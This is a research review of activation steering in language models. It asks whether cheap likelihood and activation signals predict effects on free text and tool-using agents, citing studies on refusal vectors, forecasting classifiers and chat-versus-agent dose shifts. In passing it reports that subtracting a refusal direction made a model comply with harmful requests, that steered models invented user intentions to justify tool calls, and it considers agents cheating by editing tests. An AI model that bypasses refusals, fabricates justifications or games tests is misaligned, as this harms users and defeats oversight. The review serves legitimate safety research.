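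Steering can change free text. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered summaries of chats, news stories and scientific papers in 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, using 250 articles per setting. They could control topic, sentiment and readability in all of them. In Llama 3 1B, steering at a strength of 2 raised the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1, while prompting for an optimistic tone gave 0.27. The experiment did not measure likelihoods of set answers, so it does not show whether they would have predicted these results. Sentiment and readability are also properties of style and wording, which seem easier to shift than a decision about whether to cheat.

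### Models that reason before they answer

The reasoning an agent writes before it acts puts a long stretch of text between the question and the answer. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, another ICML 2026 paper, Liu and Sreedhar tested one steering method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a related model trained to reason at length. They wrote 470 questions designed to elicit a known bias, such as ignoring how common something is. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations just before the model began to write, and used the classifier's direction as the steering vector.

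On the three question types where the models were most vulnerable, steering the chat model moved the rate of biased answers steadily between 31% and 69%, with no incoherent replies. In the reasoning model, the rate varied by only about 5 points, without a steady trend, although the researchers tried four layers. A classifier could still detect the bias from the reasoning model's activations. So finding a concept in a model's activations, which takes little compute, did not guarantee that adding that concept's direction would change the answer.

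Liu and Sreedhar tested only a fixed vector at a fixed scale, and they do not rule out that a better-calibrated one would work. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in the same reasoning model is harder to steer because it depends on the written reasoning as well as on a single direction.

### Why the two measurements disagree

One cause is that the test format forces a choice. Braun's test prompts end with "Answer: (", so the next token is almost certain to be a letter, and the model cannot refuse, hedge or ask a question. The answer labels also introduce bias. Tan and colleagues found that some vectors worked better when the target answer was A rather than B, or "Yes" rather than "No", even though they had balanced the training data. Comparing steered and unsteered models does not remove this bias, because it affects the size of the change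 between them.

Without a forced format, the reply may not begin with the scored token. Wang and colleagues, for example, found replies that began with refusals or preambles. A vector can then change the odds of A against B tenfold without any visible effect, because both letters are still very unlikely.

An effect can also fade as the model writes. *Power Steering* searched for promising vectors using the KL divergence, a measure of how far the next-token probabilities move. This measure was useful for narrowing down the candidates but predicted behaviour poorly. Sometimes a large divergence reflected only a change of formatting, or one nonsensical token followed by a nearly normal reply. The recoveries that McKenzie and colleagues observed, in which a steered model returned to its original topic, are a more dramatic example of this fading.

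The fourth cause is that the text may be scored wrongly, because strong steering damages it and a judge may mistake the damage for the behaviour. In the summaries that Braun and colleagues studied, toxicity scores for Llama 3 8B stayed low until the strength reached about 2, when the text began to collapse into repeated toxic words. A classifier counts this repetition as toxic, but it is little evidence that the model has become more inclined to insult people. At high strengths the models also invented facts to fit the target sentiment, which a sentiment score would count as success.

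Something similar may explain the odd refusal result in the table. Two of the other vectors that Im and Li tested left the refusal rating at about 4.5 whether they were added or subtracted, so the unsteered rating is probably close to that. Adding the difference-of-averages vector raised the rating to 10, but subtracting it also raised it, to 9.6. Subtracting the vector may have produced evasive or garbled replies that GPT-4 counted as refusals. If so, the text test was misleading about the vector's direction, and the letter test was more accurate.

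A simple precaution is to let the judge label a reply "unclear". *Power Steering* used this label for any reply that did not clearly choose an option. Such replies became much more common at high strengths for Power Steering and MELBO, but not for contrastive activation addition. A scorer limited to A or B would have hidden that difference.

### What likelihoods do better

Generated text can hide a real effect of steering. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. It chose to wait. At the word that determined the choice, however, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, and "shorter" and "short" had another 16% between them, so another sample could easily have chosen the car now. Without steering, none of the three short-term words was among the ten most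 likely.

Sampling enough replies would reveal such an effect, but the number needed rises quickly for rare behaviour. Suppose a vector raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 2%. A researcher would need about 2,300 replies with the vector and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. With likelihoods, the researcher can measure the change from one pass in each condition, with no sampling error.

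Scoring set answers takes little compute, so researchers can also test many intervention strengths. In *Cognitive Behavior Modeling via Activation Steering*, Kuang, Ismail and colleagues used closely spaced strengths to look for tipping points, where a small increase flips the model's answer. A study that generates text at only three or four strengths could miss a tipping point or make it look like a gradual trend.

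This precision applies only to the tokens the researcher chose to score. Likelihoods are most useful when the model would plausibly write those tokens anyway, which researchers can check by sampling a few dozen replies first. If most replies begin with a refusal or a paragraph of reasoning, measuring A against B more precisely does not help.

### From one reply to an agent

These comparisons test whether a shift in token probabilities also changes the written reply, an early step between activations and agent behaviour. If a vector changes the probabilities of the answer letters but not the reply to the same question, those probabilities alone can't support a claim about agents. The vector might still work in an agent, where the context and options are different.

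A vector that passes has still changed only one reply. None of these experiments included a tool, a failed test or a second turn, so they cannot show whether the vector changes how often an agent gets a chance to cheat, how long it keeps trying or what it does after a mistake. In one respect, likelihoods may suit agents better than chat, because a tool call has a fixed format and the name of the tool or file is often a natural token to score. But the agent usually reasons before it makes the call, and a likelihood measured before that reasoning may miss the reasoning's effect on the call.

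## Forecasting studies: cheap signals used to predict which interventions will work

Several groups have looked for a signal in the model's activations that predicts which candidate vectors will work, so that developers can choose which ones to test. The signal is available before generation or after the first few tokens. These studies often report high correlations, but how informative the correlations are depends on how each study measured success, because some used one measurement of word probabilities to predict another.

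### Predicting which words will move

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the logit lens to a model's ordinary, unsteered activations. The measure, $A_{\text{lin}}$, is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct next word above every other word in the vocabulary:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{top word of } W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell^{(i)}) = t_i\right]$$

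Here $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ on prompt $i$, $t_i$ is the correct word, and the bracket equals 1 when the two words match and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, the activations hold three numbers, the vocabulary has three words, and the model has no normalisation and no further layers. The rows of $W_U$ are (2, 0, 0) for "Europe", (0, 2, 0) for "Asia" and (1.5, 1.5, 0) for "the".

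| Prompt | Activations | "Europe" | "Asia" | "the" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France is in | (3, 0, 0) | 6 | 0 | 4.5 | Europe, correct |
| Spain is in | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | the, wrong |
| Japan is in | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | 6 | 4.5 | Asia, correct |
| India is in | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 4 | 3 | Asia, correct |

Three of the four are correct, so $A_{\text{lin}}$ is 0.75. To steer toward Asia, the researcher subtracts the European average, (2.5, 0.5, 0), from the Asian average, (0, 2.5, 0), and gets (−2.5, 2, 0). Adding this to the activations for "France is in" gives (0.5, 2, 0). The scores become 1, 4 and 3.75, and the probability of "Asia" rises from 0.2% to 55%.

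Now suppose the activations are (1, 1, 2) for every European country and (1, 1, −2) for every Asian one. The continents still differ, but only in the third number, which $W_U$ multiplies by zero. The lens's top word is therefore "the" every time, so $A_{\text{lin}}$ is 0, and adding the steering vector (0, 0, −4) changes no score. In a real model, later layers might turn that third number into words, which the lens wouldn't show.

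Billa tested the measure on 24 pairs of contrasting answers, such as Europe and Asia or solid and liquid, in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each pair, Billa compared the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ at any layer with the largest rise in the target word's probability under steering. The rank correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across the models. The measure also helped choose a layer. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa added a vector from London to Paris at layer 22, where $A_{\text{lin}}$ was highest, and the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding the vector at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect.

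### How much of that correlation is built in

A high correlation is partly built into Billa's study, because the outcome is the probability of one word and the same matrix $W_U$ produces both the signal and the outcome. Billa's own explanation of the result depends on this shared matrix: the output is roughly additive, so a vector's effect is roughly its own list of logit-lens scores. In the invented example, where no layers intervene, the outcome follows from the signal almost by arithmetic.

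A respectable $A_{\text{lin}}$ does not guarantee that steering will raise the target word's probability, because real models have further layers and Billa computed the signal without steering. For even and odd numbers on Gemma-2-2B, $A_{\text{lin}}$ was 0.27, but steering raised the target word's probability by less than one percentage point. The steering vector did not point toward the target word, and its logit lens ranked "odd" below more than 13,000 other words.

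Concepts with a low $A_{\text{lin}}$ whose words barely move under steering also inflate the correlation. On Gemma-2-2B, half of the 24 pairs were like this, with an $A_{\text{lin}}$ below 0.1. Among the other twelve, the rank correlation fell to 0.52. On Pythia-2.8B it fell to 0.50 among nine pairs. With so few pairs, neither figure is reliably different from zero. On the other three models it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93. Even on Gemma, the measure helps discard concepts whose words won't move, but it ranks the rest only roughly. For example, plant and animal had an $A_{\text{lin}}$ of 0.49 and gained 4 points, while solid and liquid had 0.21 and gained 15.

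Billa says the validation is limited to single-token tasks and names longer outputs as the main topic for future work. In one demonstration, subtracting a refusal direction made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct comply with harmful requests in full replies. But that demonstration replaced $A_{\text{lin}}$ with a measure of how well the direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it provides little evidence about $A_{\text{lin}}$.

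*Sweep Less, Steer More* notes that the measure needs a known correct token, which rules out behaviours such as sycophancy and corrigibility. Cheating at a coding task has no such token either. Billa's layer rule could also mislead if applied to behaviours. In the transformers Billa tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, $A_{\text{lin}}$ stayed at zero for roughly the first 70–80% of the layers, so the rule would predict no effect from steering there. But in the multiple-choice tests of *Sweep Less, Steer More*, the best layers for steering behaviours in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B were mostly between 11 and 18 out of 32.

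A small effect on one word doesn't imply a small effect on text. Billa's sentiment vector moved its target word by only 2 points on Gemma-2-2B, whereas Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian substantially changed the sentiment of whole summaries in other models.

### From one word to a count of words

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used word lists to choose between candidate directions. The directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into thousands of "features", each with its own direction. Researchers usually pick a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but those texts can be a very poor guide to what amplifying the feature does. Amplifying one feature that responded strongly to the word "primary" made the model write "school school school", as if it were continuing from that word.

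The output score measures what a feature does to the output instead. The researcher:

1. lists the 20 words that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature;
2. amplifies the feature strongly while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,";
3. finds whichever of the 20 words now ranks highest as the next token, and records its rank $r$ and probability $p$.

With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the score is the change in rank-weighted probability:

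$$S_{\text{out}} = \left[\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p\right]_{\text{steered}} - \left[\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p\right]_{\text{unsteered}}$$

A score near 1 means one of the listed words has become almost certain to come next. Arad and colleagues computed this score for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all. They then generated 50 texts of up to 20 tokens with each feature and counted how often the 20 listed words appeared. The words appeared an average of 0.5 to 0.6 times per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 times among features scoring at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random did not change the average.

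The outcome is now a count of certain words in a short text instead of their probability at one position, but the words are the same. A feature that makes "hair" the most likely next word after one phrase will probably also make the model produce "hair" after other phrases.

Arad and colleagues ran a second, more independent test using AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether a reply expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. They tested 1,000 pairs of concepts and features from two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Compared with using all the features, keeping only those with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the mean AxBench score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 (about 1.9-fold) and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31 (about 1.2-fold). The paper reports a larger, two- to threefold improvement because it compares the filtered results with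 lower scores that AxBench's creators had published.

The filter may also have removed the harder concepts along with their features, which would raise the average without improving steering on any given concept. Still, the result suggests that a word-based signal carries some information about text that a judge scores by other criteria. Arad and colleagues limit their claims to single residual-stream features in one model family.

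### How cleanly the training examples separate

Another family of signals does without the output matrix and looks at the contrasting examples behind the vector. If the activations for the two sets overlap heavily, the difference between their averages may be a poor guide to the behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measures this with the discriminability index $d'$. The researcher projects every training activation onto the line through the two averages, then divides the distance between the averages by the typical spread around them:

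$$d' = \frac{|\mu^+ - \mu^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

If the two sets have averages of −1 and +1 and each has a standard deviation of 0.65, $d'$ is about 3.1. The calculation uses activations the researcher already has. The two sets were well separated on this line in the nine most steerable datasets and overlapped in the nine least steerable.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a similar ratio on 38 datasets and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two sets. This ratio correlated at 0.69 to 0.82 with steerability, the slope measure that Tan and colleagues used.

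Vector length may also explain some of the correlation. A longer vector increases the ratio and, if the researchers add it at its natural length, also produces a larger shift per unit of strength. But length can't be the whole explanation, because a second measure, which uses only the angles between the vector and the individual training pairs, correlated at 0.63 to 0.82. Bhattarai and Alhanai state that their analysis is correlational and covers only multiple-choice questions, and that better separation might come with less fluent text.

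Researchers use the same format, answer options, to build these vectors and to measure their effects. In Im and Li's experiments, interventions ranked differently by their effect on answer letters than by their effect on written replies, so a signal that predicts effects on the letters well might not predict effects on the replies.

In *Predictable Steering* (ICML 2026), Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues used $d'$ to choose a layer to steer for five multiple-choice behaviours on Gemma-2-9B-IT. *Sweep Less, Steer More*, a fuller paper by the same researchers, added two models and free-text replies scored by a judge. They computed $d'$ for each of 22 layers, then checked how much of the best layer's improvement they would have got by steering at the layer with the highest $d'$. The median was 83% in multiple choice. In free text it was 89% when they built the vector from activations averaged over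 whole replies, but only 33% when they used the last token of each reply. Trying the three layers with the highest $d'$ and keeping the best raised these figures to 97%, 100% and 90%, respectively.

The free-text result is encouraging because the signal comes from training examples, while the outcome comes from a judge reading new replies. But the paper does not compare using $d'$ with steering at a fixed layer near the middle. The best layers in the multiple-choice tests are close together, so a fixed layer might do nearly as well as one chosen by $d'$.

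A higher $d'$ also does not reliably indicate better steering when vectors are built in different ways. Vectors taken from the last token of the prompt reached a $d'$ of 16 to 29, compared with at most 7 for vectors averaged over replies, but they did not steer correspondingly better. This makes $d'$ less useful to the developer with twenty candidates, who may have built them by several methods.

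The researchers also tried to classify individual outputs by projecting each finished answer onto the same line. In multiple choice, the side on which an answer fell matched the judge-free label almost perfectly for three behaviours with high $d'$, but agreement was close to chance for the two with low $d'$. In free text, agreement varied widely between behaviours, models and ways of building the vector. The researchers conclude that a method tested only on multiple-choice questions still needs checking in free text.

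### Diagnosis from the generated text

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, measured signals while a steered model was writing. One is the branching factor, the effective number of tokens the model is choosing between:

$$B_t = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

One signal is 1 when the next token is certain and 4 when four tokens are equally likely. A sharp drop may mean the model has started repeating itself. For the other signal, Jafari and colleagues applied the output matrix to the activations and to the steering vector, then used KL divergence to check whether steering had brought the two word distributions closer together.

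They steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B toward nine concepts, including London, anger and weddings, in texts that began "I think". Across 1,152 combinations of concept, model, method and strength, a regression on these signals explained 47% of the variance in one judge's scores and 54% in another's. Each score was how strongly the text expressed the concept multiplied by how coherent it was, so a text that only repeated words should not have scored well.

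This outcome is more demanding than a word count, but the study is not quite a forecast. In their conclusion, Jafari and colleagues describe the signals as available before generation finishes, but in the appendix they describe computing them over all 30 tokens that the judges scored. The regression also used steering strength as an input, and they don't report how well strength alone would have predicted the outcome. They acknowledge that nine concepts and one model family are a narrow base.

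### A forecast from six tokens

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a classifier, SteerBoost, to predict from the first six tokens of a reply whether the full reply would show the intervention to be too weak, successful or too strong. An intervention is successful if the reply expresses the intended concept and still answers the prompt coherently.

The researchers let the steered model write six tokens, then ran the unsteered model over the same text. Because the text is identical, any difference between their activations must come from the steering vector. The researchers measured, for example, how much of that difference still pointed along the vector at several tokens and layers, and used these measurements as inputs to an ensemble of decision trees.

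The test covered 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, and produced 1.4 million replies. A language model labelled the replies, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 600. For difference-of-averages vectors, SteerBoost reached a macro-F1 of about 0.80 on concepts from its training data and 0.69 to 0.72 on new ones. Macro-F1 gives the three outcomes equal weight, and random guessing would score about a third.

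Fan and colleagues also trained the classifier on strength and vector length alone, a check missing from the study by Jafari and colleagues. This simpler version scored 0.68 to 0.78 on familiar concepts and 0.52 to 0.64 on new ones. The activations therefore improve forecasts most for concepts that nobody has steered before, which is where forecasts are most needed.

The classifier was best at recognising excessive steering, catching 87–93% of those cases. It mistook 20–37% of the successes for interventions that were too weak. Even so, a search guided by SteerBoost found a successful strength about 98% as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

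A few of the 150 concepts, such as opening a reply with "Of course", depend almost entirely on the first tokens. Most of the others, such as writing like a lawyer or weighing pros and cons, depend on much more of the reply. None concerns cheating or deception, and Fan and colleagues caution that their results from two steering methods and three small models may not hold in broader settings.

### From signal to outcome

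The table lists the tests by how far the outcome is from the signal, closest first. The results use different statistics, so the numbers cannot be compared across rows.

| Test | Signal | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billa | Logit-lens accuracy on unsteered text | Rise in one word's probability | Rank correlation 0.86–0.91 |
| Arad and colleagues, word count | Probability of 20 listed words after one phrase | Count of the same 20 words in short texts | Average about doubles after filtering |
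| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Separation of activations for answer options | Shift in answer-option logits | Correlation 0.69–0.82 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Branching and divergence over 30 tokens | Judge's score for the same 30 tokens | 47–54% of variance explained |
| Arad and colleagues, AxBench | Probability of 20 listed words after one phrase | Judge's score for a reply | Mean rises 1.2- to 1.9-fold after filtering |
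| *Sweep Less, Steer More*, free text | Separation of training replies | Judge's score for new replies | Top layer gives a median 33–89% of the best gain |
| Fan and colleagues | Activations over the first six tokens | Judge's verdict on the full reply | Macro-F1 about 0.7 on new concepts |

The lower rows are better evidence that a low-compute signal can help predict behaviour beyond the words it measures. They support fairly modest uses, such as choosing a layer or narrowing the range of strengths to test. With agents, each setting a researcher can rule out in advance saves many hours of runs.

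However, every outcome in the table is a word, an answer or a single reply. An early signal might show that a vector has already made an agent incoherent, but the agent may decide to edit a test fifty turns later, after failures that had not happened when the researcher measured the signal. SteerBoost could in principle run again at each decision, but it would need training data from agents. Researchers would also need to test whether $A_{\text{lin}}$ can forecast how a vector's effect changes between chat and an agent, using the agent's actions as the outcome.

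## The same vector in chat and in an agent: direct comparisons

Several studies from 2026 steer agents, not just single replies. Pinto's comparison is the most detailed because it tests the same vectors at many strengths, on plain chat requests and on the same requests inside a tool-using scaffold. The first version (July 2026) reported the ratio of the effects in the two settings. A later revision adds new experiments and replaces the ratio with a comparison of doses.

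### One set of requests, two settings

Pinto studied vectors that push a model toward or away from refusing requests. The revision covers six open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. It has eight arms, each pairing one model with one kind of vector.

Each arm used the same 200 requests in both settings. In chat, the model received each request as an ordinary message. In the agent setting, it received the request inside a ReAct scaffold, a common format that alternates thoughts and actions, with dummy tools that always returned the same values. A reply counted as a refusal only if it was also coherent, so that a broken model's output was not mistaken for caution. As a control, Pinto ran five random vectors of equal length at every strength in both settings.

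The chat and agent setups match closely but not exactly, because only the chat prompt includes a short instruction that encourages the model to comply. This difference had no clear effect of its own in an earlier test, but that test covered only one model and one steering strength.

### Why one strength is not enough

Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve to the results in each setting. The midpoint of the curve is the half-effect dose $m$, the strength at which steering achieves half of its full effect. Pharmacologists use the same measure for drugs and call it the EC50. Pinto's main result for each arm is the shift in this dose between settings:

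$$\Delta m = m_{\text{agent}} - m_{\text{chat}}$$

A positive shift means that the agent needs a stronger push than the chat model.

An invented example shows what a ratio at one strength can hide. Suppose steering raises the refusal rate by

$$E(a) = E_{\max}\,\frac{a^4}{a^4 + m^4}$$

percentage points, with $E_{\max} = 80$ and $m = 4$ in chat. In agent A the maximum effect falls to 40 points. In agent B it stays at 80, but the half-effect dose rises to 5.26.

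| Strength | Effect in chat | Agent A (ratio to chat) | Agent B (ratio to chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 2.4 (0.50) | 1.6 (0.35) |
| 4 | 40 | 20 (0.50) | 20 (0.50) |
| 8 | 75 | 38 (0.50) | 67 (0.90) |

Testing only at strength 4 would give the same ratio for both agents, even though a higher strength would nearly solve the problem in agent B and agent A can never gain more than 40 points.

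Pinto found this ambiguity in real data. In all five arms where the ratio could be checked in the revision, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so the same vector could seem to work better or worse in the agent depending on the strength chosen. Pinto also compared the one arm whose half-effect dose rose with arms whose dose fell. In 9 of 80 comparisons, the margins of error of the two ratios overlapped, even though the doses had shifted in opposite directions.

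To measure a midpoint, Pinto required at least five strengths covering at least a fourfold range, with the midpoint inside that range in both settings. Only one of the 25 pairs of curves from the first version's experiments met this standard.

### How far the half-effect dose moved

On Llama-3.1-8B, the half-effect dose for the vector toward refusal rose by about a fifth, from 4.84 in chat to 5.85 in the agent. It fell from 33.0 to 20.6 on Qwen2.5-7B and to 62% of the chat dose on Gemma-3-12B. It did not change clearly on Qwen2.5-3B. For vectors that push away from refusal, the half-effect dose was lower in the agent than in chat in both models with usable data.

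A developer who chose a strength in chat would therefore steer Llama too weakly and Qwen2.5-7B too strongly when using them as agents. Pinto also found that a change in dose described the data better than a change in the size of the effect in all five arms tested, and in four of the five after removing the highest strengths. The curves changed shape as well as shifting along the strength axis, so the shift at the midpoint may differ from the shift elsewhere on the curve.

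The claim that the dose can move in either direction depends on Llama alone. Under a stricter rule that drops the highest strengths, Llama's shift is still positive, but its margin of error includes zero. However, Pinto's admission rules made upward shifts harder to observe than downward ones, so upward shifts may be more common than they appear from one model.

Pinto excluded a second upward shift, which appeared in OLMo-2-7B with the vector toward refusal. At one high strength, none of the 200 chat replies were coherent and only two of the agent's were. The fitting procedure dropped that strength from the chat curve but kept it in the agent curve, where a flaw in the weighting gave those two replies more influence than well-measured points. Pinto also excluded an arm on Starling-7B because its half-effect doses were too close to the strengths at which a real vector separates the two settings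 no better than random vectors do.

Pinto used the random vectors as a check and did not subtract their effects from the main curves. Subtracting these effects leaves the results for Llama, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B essentially unchanged.

The direction of the effect carried over from chat to agents better than its size. In the first version, the ratio of agent effect to chat effect ranged from 0.43 to 2.00 across six models. Pinto described this as showing "no universal sign", but the revision corrects this because every ratio is positive. A vector that made a model refuse less in chat also made it refuse less as an agent. For these models, a developer could use the chat result to predict the direction of the change but not its size, since the agent effect was less than half the chat effect in one model and twice the chat effect in another.

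### Three explanations that failed

The simplest explanation for the shift is a difference in scale. Agent prompts are three to five times as long as chat prompts, and if they also produce larger activations, adding a vector of fixed size changes those activations proportionally less. If activations were 50% larger in the agent, the half-effect dose would be 50% higher. This explanation predicts a shift in the same direction for every model, but the shifts Pinto found did not all go in the same direction. That objection again depends on Llama, but the sizes of the shifts did not fit the explanation either.

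The second explanation concerns direction. The model may already lean toward refusal in one setting before anyone steers it, so a smaller push would suffice there. Let $c_0$ be the cosine of the angle between the unsteered activations and the vector, and let $g$ be the strength divided by the length of the activations. After steering, the cosine is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{c_0 + g}{\sqrt{1 + 2c_0 g + g^2}}$$

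A strength of $g = 0.5$ gives a cosine of 0.45 when $c_0 = 0$, but a strength of about 0.29 is enough when $c_0 = 0.2$. Pinto measured $c_0$ and the length of the activations in both settings, but the formula did not reproduce the observed shifts.

Third, the same nominal strength might move the activations further in one setting than in the other. Pinto measured this movement and converted the agent's strengths into their chat equivalents. None of the shifts changed sign after the conversion. This check covered only three arms on two models, so the evidence against this explanation is the weakest of the three.

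### A change of format

The scaffold adds four things to a chat prompt: a statement that the model is an agent, the thought-and-action format, descriptions of the tools, and a loop that returns results. In the first version, Pinto added them one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. The format accounted for almost all of the change in the ratio, and none of the others had a clear effect. Partial tests on Gemma-2-9B and Yi-1.5-9B also suggested that the format was the main cause.

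The timing of the steering supports the same conclusion. When Pinto steered the model only until the first tool result arrived, most of the effect remained, while steering only after that point had no effect.

Refusal is usually an early decision, and in this experiment the model seems to have made it before it learned anything from a tool. Pinto did not record exactly how many turns each run took. In the weakest arm included in the conclusions, we can be sure only that at least 4% of runs at the half-effect dose reached a fifth turn. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an agent that fails a test ten times and then considers cheating. But it does show that changing the prompt format can substantially alter a vector's effect, even on a single early decision.

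Pinto tried five layers on Qwen2.5-7B, and the layer with the largest effect in chat was also the best in the agent. A chat test may therefore help choose which layer to steer, even if it gives the wrong steering strength for the agent.

### Forecasting the shift from word probabilities

The comparisons so far use chat behaviour to predict agent behaviour, which is the last step from words to actions. Pinto also tested whether measurements taken before the model writes anything can predict the shift in half-effect dose. This is the only part of the study that starts from a word-level readout.

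Two of the candidates came from Billa: $A_{\text{lin}}$, the logit-lens accuracy score from the forecasting studies, and a measure of how sensitive a model is to disturbances in its activations. Pinto's own candidate gives every word a positive or negative score and averages the scores over the steered model's next-token probabilities. Each method was fitted to three model families and then used to predict the shift for the fourth.

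| Method | Average error | $R^2$ | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average shift | 9.39 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| Billa's $A_{\text{lin}}$ | 68.83 | −312.9 | 4 of 4 |
| Billa's sensitivity measure | 2.96 | 0.91 | 3 of 4 |
| Pinto's word-probability measure | 0.28 | 0.999 | 4 of 4 |

Here $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as always guessing the average. A value of −312.9 means the total squared error was about 314 times as large as it would have been from guessing the average.

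$A_{\text{lin}}$ did poorly here, but Billa never claimed that it could predict a difference between two settings. Refusal also has no single correct next word, so Pinto substituted a fixed set of words associated with refusing and complying. With only four families, a line fitted to three points can miss the fourth by a wide margin, and one such miss can largely determine $R^2$. All four shifts were downward, so the last column shows only that always guessing "down" would have been right.

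The almost perfect fit of Pinto's measure to the four known cases in the table depends on one choice of scaling. Under every choice that Pinto considers defensible, $R^2$ falls below zero. Pinto then tested the measure, which is based on steered word probabilities, on its first unknown case by recording a prediction for a new model, Gemma-3-12B, before measuring its shift. The prediction failed both of the criteria set in advance.

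Billa's sensitivity measure did better than guessing on the four families. It does not use a word list, which suggests that how a disturbance spreads through the model may matter as well as which words it favours. With only four families, this is tentative but worth following up.

The difference between chat and agent activations along the steering direction also depends on whether it is measured on the prompt or on the model's own text. In the one arm where Pinto could compare the two, the difference had opposite signs.

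Pinto worked alone, mostly with models from 2024, and used an automated AI research system to design and run much of the programme. Pinto is unusually open about errors, and the revision lists eight corrections to the first version. Still, the shifts were measured on six small models, so they can't be assumed to be typical of current agents.

### A decision that comes before its reasons

Pinto's timing result suggests that steering can settle a decision early. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of tools and had to decide whether to call one.

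A simple classifier could usually predict the decision from the activations just before the model began its written reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). The researchers then used the same activations to build a difference-of-averages vector pointing toward a tool call. They steered 100 new examples in each direction and counted how often the decision flipped.

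At the highest strengths, the flip rate ranged from 11% to 79%, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. An unrelated vector of similar size, taken from a true-or-false task, flipped no decisions. The classifier's accuracy did not predict how well steering would work. On the When2Call benchmark, it classified GLM's decisions accurately, but subtracting the vector changed at most 11% of them.

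Written reasoning made Qwen3-4B easier to steer. On When2Call, with reasoning turned on, the vector flipped 49% of decisions to call a tool and 62% of decisions not to call one. With reasoning turned off, it flipped 18% and 29%. Liu and Sreedhar found the reverse for biased answers, where a model trained to reason barely responded to steering. These results suggest that reasoning can strengthen or weaken the effect of steering depending on the behaviour and the model, so a likelihood measured without reasoning could overstate or understate that effect.

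When steering flipped a decision, the model's reasoning often justified the new one. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it went through the same facts, decided that the user might mean the volume tool, and set the volume to 100.

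Two language models sorted such cases into categories. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on the category of 58 cases in which steering had produced a new tool call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B made up facts or user intentions to support the call, and in the other five it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. The split is approximate, because the judges had only the text and had to choose one category. The pattern still differs sharply from the recoveries McKenzie and colleagues reported, perhaps because steering toward an available tool fits the context and is easier to rationalise than steering off topic.

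In a longer agent run, the invented reasons could matter as much as the decision, because they stay in the transcript and the model reads them before its next action. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not test this, since each example ended with the first decision.

### Five traits in short agent runs

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) let an agent running on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B continue for up to five turns in each of 50 scenarios. The agent had tools for running code, searching the web, handling files and asking the user a question, all of which returned prerecorded results. Yap built vectors for five traits (autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference) and tested them in 35 conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs including the unsteered ones.

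At strength 2, the autonomy vector reduced the average number of questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per run and raised the average number of other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. This is an effect size of about 1, or a shift of roughly one standard deviation.

To build each vector, Yap trained a probe to tell prompts that call for the trait from prompts that discourage it. The probe's accuracy can be measured without running the agent, but it predicted the vector's effect on the agent poorly. The probes for risk-taking and tool use came from the same layer and were almost equally accurate, with an $R^2$ of 0.795 and 0.792. But the tool-use vector raised the number of actions, with an effect size of 0.39, while Yap reports no increase for the risk vector at any strength. A separate comparison in the paper gives the risk vector an effect of 0.26, so "no increase" may be too strong. Across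 all five traits, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the best effect on the number of actions is only about 0.3.

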